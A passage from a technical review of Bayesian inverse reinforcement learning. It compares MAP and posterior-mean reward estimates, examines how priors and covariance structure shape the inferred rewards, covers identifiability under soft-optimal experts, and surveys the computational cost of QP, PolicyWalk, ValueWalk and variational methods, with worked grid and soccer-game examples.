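The posterior mean is the right summary for an apprentice that wants the highest average return. Bajgar and colleagues mention planning with it as one option in their work on PAC apprenticeship learning, but warn that a good average may not be enough where errors are dangerous. They aim instead for a policy whose loss is below some limit with high probability, which cannot be checked from a single reward vector.

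Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that planning with either the mean or the MAP reward ignores risk. They maximise a weighted sum of the average return and the average over the worst few per cent of sampled rewards. Because a policy's return is linear in its discounted visits, this maximisation is a linear program. In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing machine parts, where not replacing them was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The policy for the mean reward never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones.

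Caution may make little difference in less extreme problems. In their work on Q-based variational IRL, Bajgar and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, using accurate posterior samples. They used a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100. Under the true reward, the policy optimized for the mean scored 75.4 and the cautious policy, optimized for the worst tenth of cases, scored 75.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the worst tenth of the posterior, the mean policy scored 59.9 and the cautious policy 62.1.

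The MAP estimate is most useful when the observer wants one coherent explanation of the behaviour and the posterior has several separate peaks. In that case, the mean may fall between the peaks and correspond to none of them. With complete data, however, Qiao and Beling's posterior has only one peak. If the prior mean is infeasible, that peak lies at the edge of the feasible set, where the reward explains the expert's choices least well.

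Because the quadratic program is convex, a solver can find the MAP estimate, which is the peak of the posterior. An observer who chooses the MAP estimate for this reason is choosing it for ease of computation, since convexity doesn't guarantee that the peak represents the rest of the distribution. The convexity of the feasible set is at least as good an argument for the posterior mean, because it keeps the mean consistent with the expert.

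## What the prior contributes

An observer's estimate of the reward depends on both the expert's behavior and the prior, whether the observer reports the posterior's peak or its mean. Under Qiao and Beling's hard likelihood, the prior has a large influence, and watching the expert for longer does not reduce it.

### What more data can settle

Once the observer has seen the expert's choice in every state, further observations only repeat those choices. The posterior remains the prior restricted to the feasible cone, so the odds between any two rewards inside the cone are the same as under the prior. This restriction can add only a little information. There are mⁿ deterministic policies, so learning which one the expert follows provides, on average, at most n log₂ m bits, where a bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For a 16 × 16 grid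 with five actions, the limit is 594 bits, or about 2.3 for each of the 256 unknown rewards.

Observing the expert in new environments can narrow down the rewards when longer observation in the same environment cannot. Suppose the expert must choose between state 2 for certain and a lottery that leads to state 1 with probability p and otherwise to state 3, and then stays wherever it lands. Its choice shows whether r₂ is above or below pr₁ + (1 − p)r₃. If r₂ lies between r₁ and r₃, repeating this with other values of p locates r₂ between them as precisely as the observer likes. But no choice by an optimal expert reveals the scale or the level of the rewards.

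A soft-optimal expert reveals more, because the observer can learn how often it takes each action as well as which one it prefers. In the closed form that Shehab and colleagues use, r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P_a(s, s′)V(s′), any choice of V gives a reward that explains the observed probabilities π(a|s). Adding the discounted expected value of the next state to this reward gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + β log π(a|s). The probabilities in each state sum to one, so β log Σ exp(Q/β) equals V(s), as soft-optimality requires.

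Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that no other rewards are consistent with the policy. The expert's probabilities therefore determine the nm entries of the reward up to the n numbers in V. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms this count. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined in places the expert never reaches.

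Adding the terms in V to a reward is known as potential shaping. The agent gains V(s) in each state and loses the discounted V of the next one, so over a whole path everything cancels except V at the start. This cancellation depends on the discount factor. In the two-state example, take V = (1, 0) and γ = 0.9. The shaping terms are 0.1 for staying in state 1, 1 for leaving it, 0 for staying in state 2 and −0.9 for leaving it. With these terms alone, every policy earns 1 from state 1. If γ falls to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, staying in state 1 is worth 0.2, while moving to state 2 and staying there is still worth 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same construction, with V nonzero in a single state. The example also suggests why observing a second expert with a different discount factor or different dynamics can determine the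 reward up to a constant. This works when constants are the only shaping terms that leave behavior unchanged in both environments.

If rewards depend only on the state, one soft-optimal expert can be enough to determine them up to a constant, because most choices of V would make the reward depend on the action. For the expert who moved to state 1 with probability 0.9, r₁ − r₂ had to be about 2.44, and the prior determined only the overall level of the rewards. If rewards can also depend on the action, the prior determines V entirely. One reason Bajgar and colleagues give for keeping a posterior is that several rewards can explain the behaviour equally well, even in the limit of many demonstrations.

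*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* avoids a prior by using the logarithm of the policy as a stand-in reward, which amounts to setting V to zero. The stand-in gives correct differences in value between policies as long as the environment stays the same. To obtain the reward itself, the paper imposes a normalisation. This could, for example, set the reward for a particular action to zero in every state, which determines V through a Bellman equation. Such a rule is like a prior with no uncertainty about the quantity it fixes.

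### Mean, variances and correlations

The formula for the quadratic program's solution, r̂ = μ + ΣGᵀλ, separates what the expert contributes from what the prior does. It comes from setting the slope of ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) − λᵀGr to zero. The expert's behaviour and the dynamics determine the inequalities Gr ≥ 0, the prior supplies μ and Σ, and the multipliers λ adjust until every inequality holds. (The bounds on r again play no part.)

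½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) − λᵀGr

The prior mean μ sets the scale and level of the estimated reward r̂. Doubling every entry of μ doubles r̂, and adding 10 to every entry of μ adds 10 to every entry of r̂, because rewards in the feasible set stay feasible under both changes.

The variances decide which rewards give way when the mean contradicts the expert. In the two-state example with μ = (0, 1), the only distinct row of G is g = (1, −1). Solving gᵀr̂ = 0 gives λ = 1/(gᵀΣg). With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, gᵀΣg is 5 and λ is 0.2, so

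r̂ = (0, 1) + 0.2 × (4, −1) = (0.8, 0.8).

With equal variances the answer was (0.5, 0.5). Now the less certain reward moves by 0.8 and the more certain one by 0.2, in proportion to their variances.

The MAP estimate r̂ depends on Σ only through the ratios between its entries. Multiplying all of Σ by 100 divides λ by 100 and leaves r̂ unchanged, so an observer who is nearly certain of μ gets the same estimate as one who is guessing. The posterior mean does depend on the observer's confidence. For μ = (0, 1), it moves from (0.92, 0.08) when Σ = I to about (5.96, −4.96) when every variance is 100.

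When rewards are correlated in the prior, correcting one also changes the others. If the variances are still 4 and 1 but the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the answer becomes (1.33, 1.33), which is higher than both prior means. Raising r₁ now makes a higher r₂ more plausible, so r₂ rises too, and r₁ must increase further to match it.

Prior correlations can also change the estimate for a state whose reward the behaviour does not constrain. If we add a state 3 that the agent cannot reach from the other two, and from which both actions lead to state 1, no inequality involves r₃. Suppose r₃ has a prior mean of 0, all the variances are 1, and r₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with r₁ and none with r₂. The program then returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.45). The estimate of 0.45 for r₃ is only as reliable as the prior belief that states 1 and 3 have similar rewards.

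### Which prior expresses which belief

Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating the rewards as independent and identically distributed when the observer has no other information, on the grounds that this assumes the least. They then match the shape of the distribution to the kind of task. Their choices have very different consequences for someone who wants a MAP estimate under the hard likelihood:

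| Prior on the rewards | Belief it expresses | MAP problem under the hard likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −r_max and r_max | No reward in the range is more plausible than another | Every feasible reward in the range ties |
| Gaussian with mean zero | Most rewards are small | A QP, which returns zero |
| Laplacian with mean zero | Most rewards are negligible and a few are large | An LP, which returns zero |
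| Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range | Each state is either a goal or nearly worthless | Not convex, with an unbounded density at the ends |
| Ising | Neighbouring states have related rewards | Not convex in general |

The Laplacian is also the prior in the Bayesian reading of Ng and Russell's linear program.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the Beta prior for planning problems, where they expect most states to have low or negative rewards and a few goal states to have high ones. The density they print does not fully match this expectation, because it excludes negative rewards and is symmetric between 0 and r_max, with about 20% of the probability in the top tenth of the range and about 20% in the bottom tenth. An observer who expects one goal in a hundred states needs a version skewed toward low rewards.

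The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets and drops the assumption of independence. Its density is proportional to

exp(−J Σ r(s)r(s′) − H Σ r(s)),

where the first sum is over pairs of neighbouring states. With this sign convention, a negative J makes neighbours tend to agree, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. Ramachandran and Amir tried it on adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked, so one can treat states as neighbours when they differ in a single fact. Many facts are irrelevant at any given moment. Once the agent has picked up the treasure chest, for instance, the lock on the door no longer matters, and the two states that differ in it should have similar rewards.

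They generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and found that the Ising prior gave significantly smaller reward errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors. They did not report whether the resulting policies were better. The result is stronger evidence for modelling correlations between rewards than for the Ising formula itself. A Gaussian prior can also favour similar rewards in neighbouring states if we replace the Ising prior's products with squared differences between neighbours and add a squared penalty on each reward. The MAP problem is then a convex QP, but the prior still needs an informative mean.

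A mean of zero is less harmful when the likelihood is graded. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) puts independent zero-mean Gaussian priors on the rewards, so that states get no reward where the data are uninformative. The paper argues that this is generally safer than assuming incentives in states no agent can reach. It also puts an exponential prior on the entropy weight, assuming that demonstrations will be fairly consistent. An accurate prior helps in such models too. In Choi and Kim's grid tests, replacing the uniform prior with the true Gaussian cut reward errors to between about a sixth and a quarter of their size.

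### A soccer game with six priors

In their paper on zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues tested whether the mean or the covariance matters more. They used the same 4 × 5 soccer game as in their comparison of single-agent and multi-agent methods, with the "shoot" action included. The two players, A and B, move at the same time. Each can step in one of four directions or stand still, and whoever has the ball can also shoot. If the players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6 in the main experiment. A player scores by carrying the ball into one of two goal squares or by shooting successfully, and a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's square. The discount factor is 0.9.

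The observer sees the complete policies of both players. These policies form an equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing policy alone. For fixed policies, the equilibrium condition is again a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, so a Gaussian prior gives a convex QP. The reward depends on the state and both players' actions, so with 800 states and six actions per player, the reward vector has up to 28,800 entries.

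Lin and colleagues tried three prior means for A's rewards, with the opposite values for B's:

- The weak mean is again 0.8 where A has the ball and −0.8 where B has it.
- The median mean gives 1 point for having the ball in any of the four squares on the scoring side, and 0.5 for any shot.
- The strong mean is the same, except that it gives the 1 point only in the two true goal squares.

They combined each mean with two covariance matrices. The identity matrix treats all the rewards as independent. The structured matrix expresses the beliefs that the value of a shot depends only on where the shooter stands and that all other actions in a given state earn the same reward. It gives rewards that should be equal a correlation of almost exactly 1. Even without using the game's symmetry, this effectively reduces the 28,800 rewards to about 840 numbers, one for each state and one for each player's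 shot from each square.

The table shows the root-mean-square error in the inferred probabilities of a successful shot. It also shows how often a third player, C, beat B when C planned with the inferred rewards and B planned with the true ones. C played 10,000 games at each of three new probabilities of losing the ball, and the percentages exclude games that no one won.

| Basis for C's policy | Error in shot probabilities | C's wins, ball changes hands 40% of the time | 100% of the time | Never |
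|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mean, identity | 0.454 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Median mean, identity | 0.217 | 37.6% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong mean, identity | 0.206 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Weak mean, structured | 0.067 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Median mean, structured | 0.039 | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Strong mean, structured | 0.026 | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| True rewards | – | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
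| Random play | – | 22.8% | 19.2% | 22.9% |

Even the weakest mean with the structured covariance matrix did far better than the strongest mean with the identity matrix, and with that weakest mean and the structured matrix, C drew with B. Lin and colleagues conclude that the covariance has more influence than the mean.

The errors also show how much the program learned from the play. With the shot probabilities in the comparison paper, leaving every estimate at the weak mean's 0.8 would give an error of about 0.49. The program with the identity matrix reached 0.45, so it learned almost nothing about shooting from two complete policies. With the structured matrix, the error fell to 0.07. When A chooses to shoot in one state, the structured matrix uses that choice to inform the estimates for every state in which A stands on that square, whereas the identity matrix uses it only for the rewards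 in that state's inequalities.

C won no games with the weak mean and the identity matrix, even though random play won about a fifth. Lin and colleagues do not explain this in detail, but the weak mean rewards possession and not scoring. After a goal, the game restarts with the ball assigned at random, so a player who values possession has a reason never to score.

This comparison favours covariance to some extent. The structured matrix encodes two assumptions about exactly which facts determine the value of a shot, and both are true in this game. None of the three prior means contains the shot probabilities, which the error measures. Lin and colleagues did not test a structured matrix that encoded a false assumption, such as that shots are equally good from every square. With correlations so close to 1, the program would have had great difficulty correcting it.

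Another of their tests shows that the prior largely determines some of the estimates even with the best matrix. They repeated the experiment with different probabilities of losing the ball, and the estimates of the shot probabilities were worse when a player was less likely to lose it. When the probability of losing the ball is 0.2, a player has at least a 41% chance of dribbling to the goal, so nobody shoots from squares where a shot succeeds 10% or 30% of the time. The inequalities for those shots hold strictly, so their multipliers are zero and the estimates stay close to the prior mean.

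### The same priors with a single-agent model

In the comparison paper, Lin and colleagues also gave the single-agent program the structured matrix and the three means. They then ran 5,000 games at each setting, with A using the single-agent rewards and B using the rewards from the game model. If both sets of rewards were accurate, the players would be evenly matched.

| Prior mean | B's wins, ball never changes hands | 60% of the time | 100% of the time |
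|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

B won every decided game with two of the three prior means. A did worse with the strong mean than with the median mean, even though the strong mean is closer to the truth, so a better prior did not reliably make up for the wrong model.

When B's policy is fixed, A's equilibrium policy is optimal for A's true rewards averaged over B's actions, so those averaged rewards satisfy the single-agent constraints. But the single-agent program leaves out every inequality that comes from B's choices, so more of the answer depends on the prior. The averaged rewards also depend on B's policy during the observation, and they change when B changes policy.

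### Can a prior be neutral?

A uniform prior over a box of rewards can make some policies much more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts. An observer who knows nothing about the task and wants a prior that favours nothing therefore cannot assume that a uniform one is neutral.

The two-state example shows the size of the effect. Let the reward depend on the action, with all four entries uniform between −1 and 1, and let γ = 0.9. Going to state 1 and staying there is optimal with probability 34%, and the same is true of state 2. Always switching is optimal with probability 29%, but always staying put with probability only 3%, because it requires the two states to be almost equally good to stay in. If the reward depends only on the state, always staying and always switching both have probability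 zero of being optimal.

Lazzati and Metelli give every deterministic policy the same volume. For a fixed policy, they describe a reward by its values V and its advantages, which measure how far each action falls short of the policy's own choice. Converting these into rewards multiplies volumes by the determinant of I − γP_π, which differs between policies. To cancel this factor, they bound V more tightly for policies with a larger determinant, while keeping the bounds on the advantages the same for every policy.

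This construction also explains why the centroid (the average reward over the feasible part of the set) reduces to one for the expert's actions and zero for the others. V averages to zero because its positive and negative values balance. The expert's action has an advantage of zero, and the advantage of each rejected action averages to the same negative number. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the centroid is log π(a|s), the same stand-in reward as before. For a Boltzmann expert, it is log(π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)).

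With a prior that treats all policies alike, the inferred reward therefore only restates the expert's behaviour, which explains the result on the grid with reversed arrows. To infer a goal instead, the observer needs a prior under which the expert is more likely to be pursuing a goal than to prefer pressing certain keys.

It is also debatable whether the uniform box is biased at all. Someone whose beliefs are uniform over rewards should be surprised to see an expert stay put everywhere, since this requires two rewards to be nearly equal. Making policies equally probable is neutral over behaviour instead of rewards, but only in one environment. The new set depends on the dynamics, the discount factor and the model of the expert, so its volumes may not be equal in another environment. Lazzati and Metelli accept part of this. They do not claim that the expert's reward came from their distribution,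 and they present it as a mathematical tool for choosing a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic planning.

### Structure that changes over time

Shehab and colleagues instead assume a great deal of structure. Letting the reward change at every step makes the ambiguity worse, because each step has its own V. They resolve this ambiguity in one of two ways.

The first approach picks the reward that changes the fewest times. A greedy method solves this problem exactly, although minimising a count of changes is usually hard. It works backwards from the last step, extends the current interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, and starts a new interval when none can. On a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five changes of reward, it found all five from the exact policy. When the policy was estimated from trajectories, the method needed eight million of them to find every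 change, and with one million it found 3.5 on average. With less data it reported fewer changes, so the prior for simplicity dominated where the evidence was weak.

The second is to assume that the same few unknown features explain the rewards at every time step. A matrix with one column of rewards per step then has low rank. Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute for its rank. Their simulated agent had changing desires for home and for water, and the method recovered both features. They then blocked some passages in one grid and made some squares sticky in another, and measured the average log-likelihood that different policies assigned to optimal behaviour in the new grids. In the blocked grid, the policy based on the inferred rewards scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true rewards and −1.285 for copying the original policy.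 In the sticky grid, the corresponding scores were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.302. As with the structured matrix in the soccer game, the assumed structure was true in these tests.

### Weighing a guess against an imperfect expert

For an optimal expert, the method of Junca and Leiva is, apart from the sign and the bounds, Qiao and Beling's QP with action-dependent rewards, a guessed cost vector as μ, and Σ = I. If the expert is not optimal for any permitted cost, they minimise

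α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the expert's shortfall under c),

where ĉ is the guess. The program with a price C on shortfalls has the same form. Overall confidence matters again here, since a larger α keeps the answer closer to the guess.

The paper tests the method on a shop that can store 15 units and faces an average demand of 10. The true costs were 3 for ordering a unit and 0.5 for holding one, and the selling price was 15. The expert behaved as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. The observer guessed 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the price. With α = 0.1, the method returned about 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, and its policy differed from the best one only when the shop was nearly full. The estimated order cost is closer to the truth than the guess was, but the estimated holding cost is slightly further away, having moved toward the expert's mistaken value.

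In another test, the expert was optimal and the guess was wrong by up to 100%. The error in the learned costs grew with the error in the guess. This would be expected from the cone of feasible rewards, because even perfect behaviour corrects a guess only as far as the inequalities require. When the guess was right and the expert was not, a larger α improved the learned costs, and the learned policy outperformed the expert at every α tested. The paper leaves open how to choose α without knowing whether to trust the guess or the expert. It also insists that the guess come from outside the demonstrations, for instance from market prices, because a guess fitted to the demonstrations would already explain them and leave no disagreement between the two to weigh.

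### Reporting the whole feasible set

An observer who distrusts every prior can report the feasible set instead. Kim and colleagues do this for several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of the best policy. Each limit imposes a linear constraint on the reward, so the set of rewards that satisfy all of them never grows as demonstrators are added. It shrinks if a new demonstrator visits enough new states and actions and has a low enough limit.

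They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 under the inferred reward. With all 20, this gap shrank to 0.043, while a maximum entropy method's gap barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Different experts can therefore provide information that repeated observation of one expert cannot. The guarantee depends on the stated limits, though, because a limit that is too strict may exclude the true reward.

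The set still contains constant rewards, so Kim and colleagues need another rule to pick one reward for planning. They choose the reward that maximises the gap in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse, such as acting at random. Planning for the worst reward in the set would avoid this choice, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that the set must then be bounded, because otherwise every policy's worst possible loss is infinite. They add that it is unclear what bias particular bounds introduce.

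## What each method costs to compute

Qiao and Beling's quadratic program requires no planning because the expert supplies the policy. With n states and m actions, it has n unknown rewards and n(m − 1) nontrivial inequalities. The observer inverts I − γP_π, which takes on the order of n³ operations, and then multiplies P_π − P_a by the inverse for each action a. These multiplications take about mn³ operations if any action can lead to any state, and far fewer if each action can lead to only a few states.

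A standard solver can then solve the QP. Interior-point solvers, a common choice, typically need a few dozen iterations and solve a linear system with n unknowns in each. Assembling each system from the inequalities takes about (m − 1)n³ operations. On a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, this is about 67 million operations, which an ordinary computer performs in well under a second. Zhu and colleagues solved their linear program on a problem of this size in 1.65 seconds.

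Memory becomes a problem as the grid grows. An entry of (I − γP_π)⁻¹ is positive whenever the expert can eventually get from one state to the other, so the matrix is usually dense even if each move reaches only neighbouring squares. A 100 × 100 grid with five actions has 10,000 states and 40,000 inequalities, each of which can involve all 10,000 rewards. Storing these 4 × 10⁸ coefficients takes about 3.2 GB at eight bytes each, before the solver makes any copies. Each iteration takes about 4 × 10¹² operations, or 40 seconds on a machine that performs 10¹¹ per second.

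Qiao and Beling assume that the states, values and transition probabilities fit in memory, but the dense program may not fit even when they do. On the 100 × 100 grid, the transition probabilities take up only a few megabytes because each action leads to at most five squares.

One remedy is to use fewer unknowns, as in Dong's survey, which treats IRL as inverse optimisation with the reward weights as the decision variables. With 36 features, the constraint matrix for 10,000 states would shrink to about 12 MB, and the observer would solve 36 linear systems instead of inverting a matrix. But this brings back the hand-picked features that Qiao and Beling wanted to avoid.

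### Using values as the unknowns

A better remedy for state-only rewards keeps one reward per state and changes the variable. Since r = (I − γP_π)V, the observer can solve for the values V:

minimise ½[(I − γP_π)V − μ]ᵀΣ⁻¹[(I − γP_π)V − μ]

subject to (P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0 for every action a, and r_min ≤ (I − γP_π)V ≤ r_max.

The program no longer contains a matrix inverse. Each V corresponds to exactly one r, so the program is still a convex QP and has the same solution as before. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, μ = (0, 1) and Σ = I, the solution is V = (5, 5), which gives the same rewards as the original program, (0.5, 0.5).

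Each inequality now involves only the states that the expert's action or the rejected action can reach in one step. On the 100 × 100 grid that is at most five states, so the 40,000 inequalities contain about 200,000 nonzero coefficients instead of 4 × 10⁸ and fit in a few megabytes. A sparse solver can use the layout of a two-dimensional grid to solve each linear system in on the order of n^1.5 operations instead of n³.

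The prior's inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹, must also be sparse. It is diagonal if the rewards are independent, and it links only neighbouring states if the prior penalises squared differences between neighbours. A Gaussian process kernel usually gives a dense Σ⁻¹, which would take 0.8 GB to store here. The saving from sparsity also disappears if actions can lead to almost any state.

Using values also reduces the computation needed for the posterior mean under the hard likelihood. The posterior over V is again a truncated Gaussian, and a Gibbs sampler can redraw one value at a time within the interval that satisfies the inequalities. With a sparse prior, one pass through all 10,000 values uses each of the 200,000 constraint entries about once and requires no planning. If the feasible set is narrow, successive samples may be very similar, so the observer may need many passes.

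### What the 2011 timings measured

Qiao and Beling published one table of computing times. It covers their QP, their version of GPIRL and Ng and Russell's linear method, with averages in seconds over 50 simulations:

| Grid | Linear method | Quadratic program | GPIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.61 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| 20 × 20 | 20.05 | 15.75 | 9.32 |
| 30 × 30 | 75.12 | 64.30 | 35.11 |

The times are for the stage after inference, in which an apprentice uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for a reward that the method has already recovered. Qiao and Beling give no times for inferring the reward, so these results don't show that GPIRL is the fastest way to do it.

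GPIRL's inference is probably slower than the QP. It has a reward for every state-action pair, so a complete policy on the 30 × 30 grid gives 4,500 unknowns, compared with the QP's 900. A direct Newton step solves a system of that size, which takes about 125 times as many operations as solving one with 900 unknowns.

Qiao and Beling suggest that their methods "shape" the reward, giving the apprentice more feedback along the way. This is plausible for GPIRL, whose rewards depend on the action and can favour the right move immediately. The size of the rewards is another possible explanation, since Qiao and Beling do not report the apprentice's stopping rule. Value iteration, for example, applies Bellman's equation repeatedly until the values change by less than some tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and a fixed tolerance, multiplying every reward by 100 adds about 44 rounds without changing the optimal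 policy. Ng and Russell's program tends to push rewards to their bounds, so its apprentice may have taken longer because its rewards were larger.

### Methods that plan as they search

Under the Boltzmann likelihood, each new reward may require planning. PolicyWalk reduces this work by remembering its current policy.

Choi and Kim's gradient method keeps a list of every policy it has found. With each policy π it stores a matrix H_π, defined so that π is optimal for a reward R exactly when H_πR ≤ 0. These are Ng and Russell's inequalities again, for rewards that depend on the action. Each iteration works as follows:

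1. Move the reward a short distance in the direction that raises the posterior fastest.
2. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the new reward.
3. If it isn't, look through the list for a policy that is.
4. If the list contains none, solve the MDP, compute the new policy's matrix and add both to the list.

The gradient also requires a matrix inverse that depends only on the policy, so the method can reuse that as well. The list is especially useful if the search zigzags across the boundary between two regions, because both policies are already on it. But the list can take a lot of memory. On Choi and Kim's 24 × 24 grid with four actions, H_π has 2,304 rows and columns and takes about 42 MB if stored in full. When the reward is a weighted sum of 36 features, the method can instead store the product of H_π and the feature matrix, which takes less than 1 MB.

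Choi and Kim plot reward error and policy loss against processor time for their gradient method and for Ramachandran and Amir's sampler on this grid. The time axis runs to 80 seconds for 36 weights and 800 seconds for 144, which gives a rough idea of how quickly computing time grew. They report no figures for the sampler with 576 or 1,024 weights, presumably because it was too slow, but the gradient method handled both. With the true Gaussian prior, its policy losses were 0.40 and 0.87, similar to those on the smaller problems. However, the gradient method returns only one reward, which may be a local optimum.

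### Sampling values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples the whole posterior without planning. It relies on the same change of variable as the sparse QP. Finding Q* from a reward means solving an MDP, but finding the reward from Q* takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P_a(s, s′) max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′), summing over the next state s′.

The sampler therefore proposes Q-values, uses them directly in the likelihood, and computes the rewards only to evaluate the prior. For state-only rewards, it can propose V instead. In the two-state example, if it proposes V = (10, 9), state 1 is the better destination from both states, so r₁ = 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 and r₂ = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

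As with Lazzati and Metelli's volumes, the change of variable requires a factor of det(I − γP_π) in the prior density, where π is the best policy for the proposed values. The factor changes only when π does, so the sampler can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference in practice. The omission would be harmless if the data settled which policy is best, but it may matter when the data are weak. In the two-state example with action-dependent rewards, the factor is 0.19 if switching is always best and 0.01 if staying is always best, so omitting it would multiply the odds of "always stay" against "always switch" by 19.

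Because the calculation is simple, ValueWalk can also compute the slope of the posterior, which it does by replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation. It then uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the slope to propose points that are far away but still probable. To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC but still plans. They timed all three on grid worlds, in seconds per effective sample, meaning the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give:

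| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, HMC made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and ValueWalk, which avoids planning, was another 24 times faster. A thousand effective samples would take nearly three days with PolicyWalk, about five hours with HMC and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. ValueWalk's time hardly changes between 36 and 144 states, probably because fixed software overheads account for most of it on such small problems, so the trend may not hold for thousands of states.

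ValueWalk also works with continuous states when a parametric function represents Q, but much more slowly. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Training took between 2 and 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor. AVRIL, an earlier method that fits an approximate posterior over rewards but only a single estimate of Q, took between one and five minutes. Both came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, and ValueWalk needed fewer to do so.

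### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling one

In 2026 Bajgar and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty in Q without the computation that sampling requires. Their Q-based variational IRL assumes that the posterior over Q* is approximately Gaussian and adjusts its means and covariances by gradient descent. The objective rewards a good fit to the expert's choices and penalises distance from the prior.

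The maximum in the reward formula is difficult to handle because the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. The method takes the actions one at a time, computes the exact mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussians, and treats the result as Gaussian before comparing it with the next action. The reward is then a linear combination of Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian. A second approximation replaces the average of the Boltzmann probabilities over the uncertain Q-values with a formula.

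Bajgar and colleagues tested these approximations on the same 100 random 8 × 8 grids they used to compare average-case and cautious policies. The expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so at least 39 of the 64 states were unobserved. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the true rewards contained 90.1% with the new method, 88.8% with ValueWalk and 52.1% with AVRIL, which was therefore overconfident. On the 0-to-100 scale from the policy comparison, the policy for the mean reward scored 70.8 with the new method, 75.4 with ValueWalk and −22.2 with AVRIL, which is worse than a random policy.

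Each training run on the grids, the spacecraft task and a driving simulator took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core. Learning two Atari games from raw pixels took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on a graphics processor. The method scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, which estimates Q without its uncertainty. These scores show that the method can handle large problems, but they can't be used to check its uncertainty estimates, because no accurate posterior is available for comparison in these games.

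### Dividing the work among processors

Katupilla and Lakshminath's method still requires planning, but divides the computation among several processors. Their demonstrations come from an unknown number of experts, so the sampler alternates between assigning trajectories to groups and updating each group's reward weights. Each likelihood calculation applies a softened version of Bellman's equation 100 times. With γ = 0.95, this reduces the error in the values to less than 0.6% of its initial size.

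The test problem was a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects, with 20 trajectories from two kinds of expert. On one processor, 500 rounds took 134.3 seconds and assigned every trajectory correctly. The trajectories were then divided among several workers, with results merged after each round, and runs of 100 rounds were timed. Grouping accuracy is 1 for a perfect assignment and about 0 for a random one.

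| Workers | Seconds | Grouping accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 0.035 |

Eight workers gave the largest speedup, 4.79 times, but the groups they found were close to random. Each worker updates the weights independently, so copies of the same group end up with different weights. The merging step treats two groups as the same only if their weights agree to within 10⁻⁶, so it counts these copies as separate groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose having one process update all the weights while the workers handle only the assignments. For now, the useful speedup is 2.76 times with two workers, and they attribute part of it to the time needed to compile the code.

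They also argue that the workers infer the rewards accurately, because the error in the weights stays roughly constant as workers are added. But the error was already large in the serial run, where it averaged 1.355, measured as the distance between weight vectors scaled to length one. Two such vectors at that distance have a cosine similarity of only 0.08, so they are almost unrelated. The sampler can evidently separate the experts without recovering their rewards well.

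### Continuous states and randomly chosen constraints

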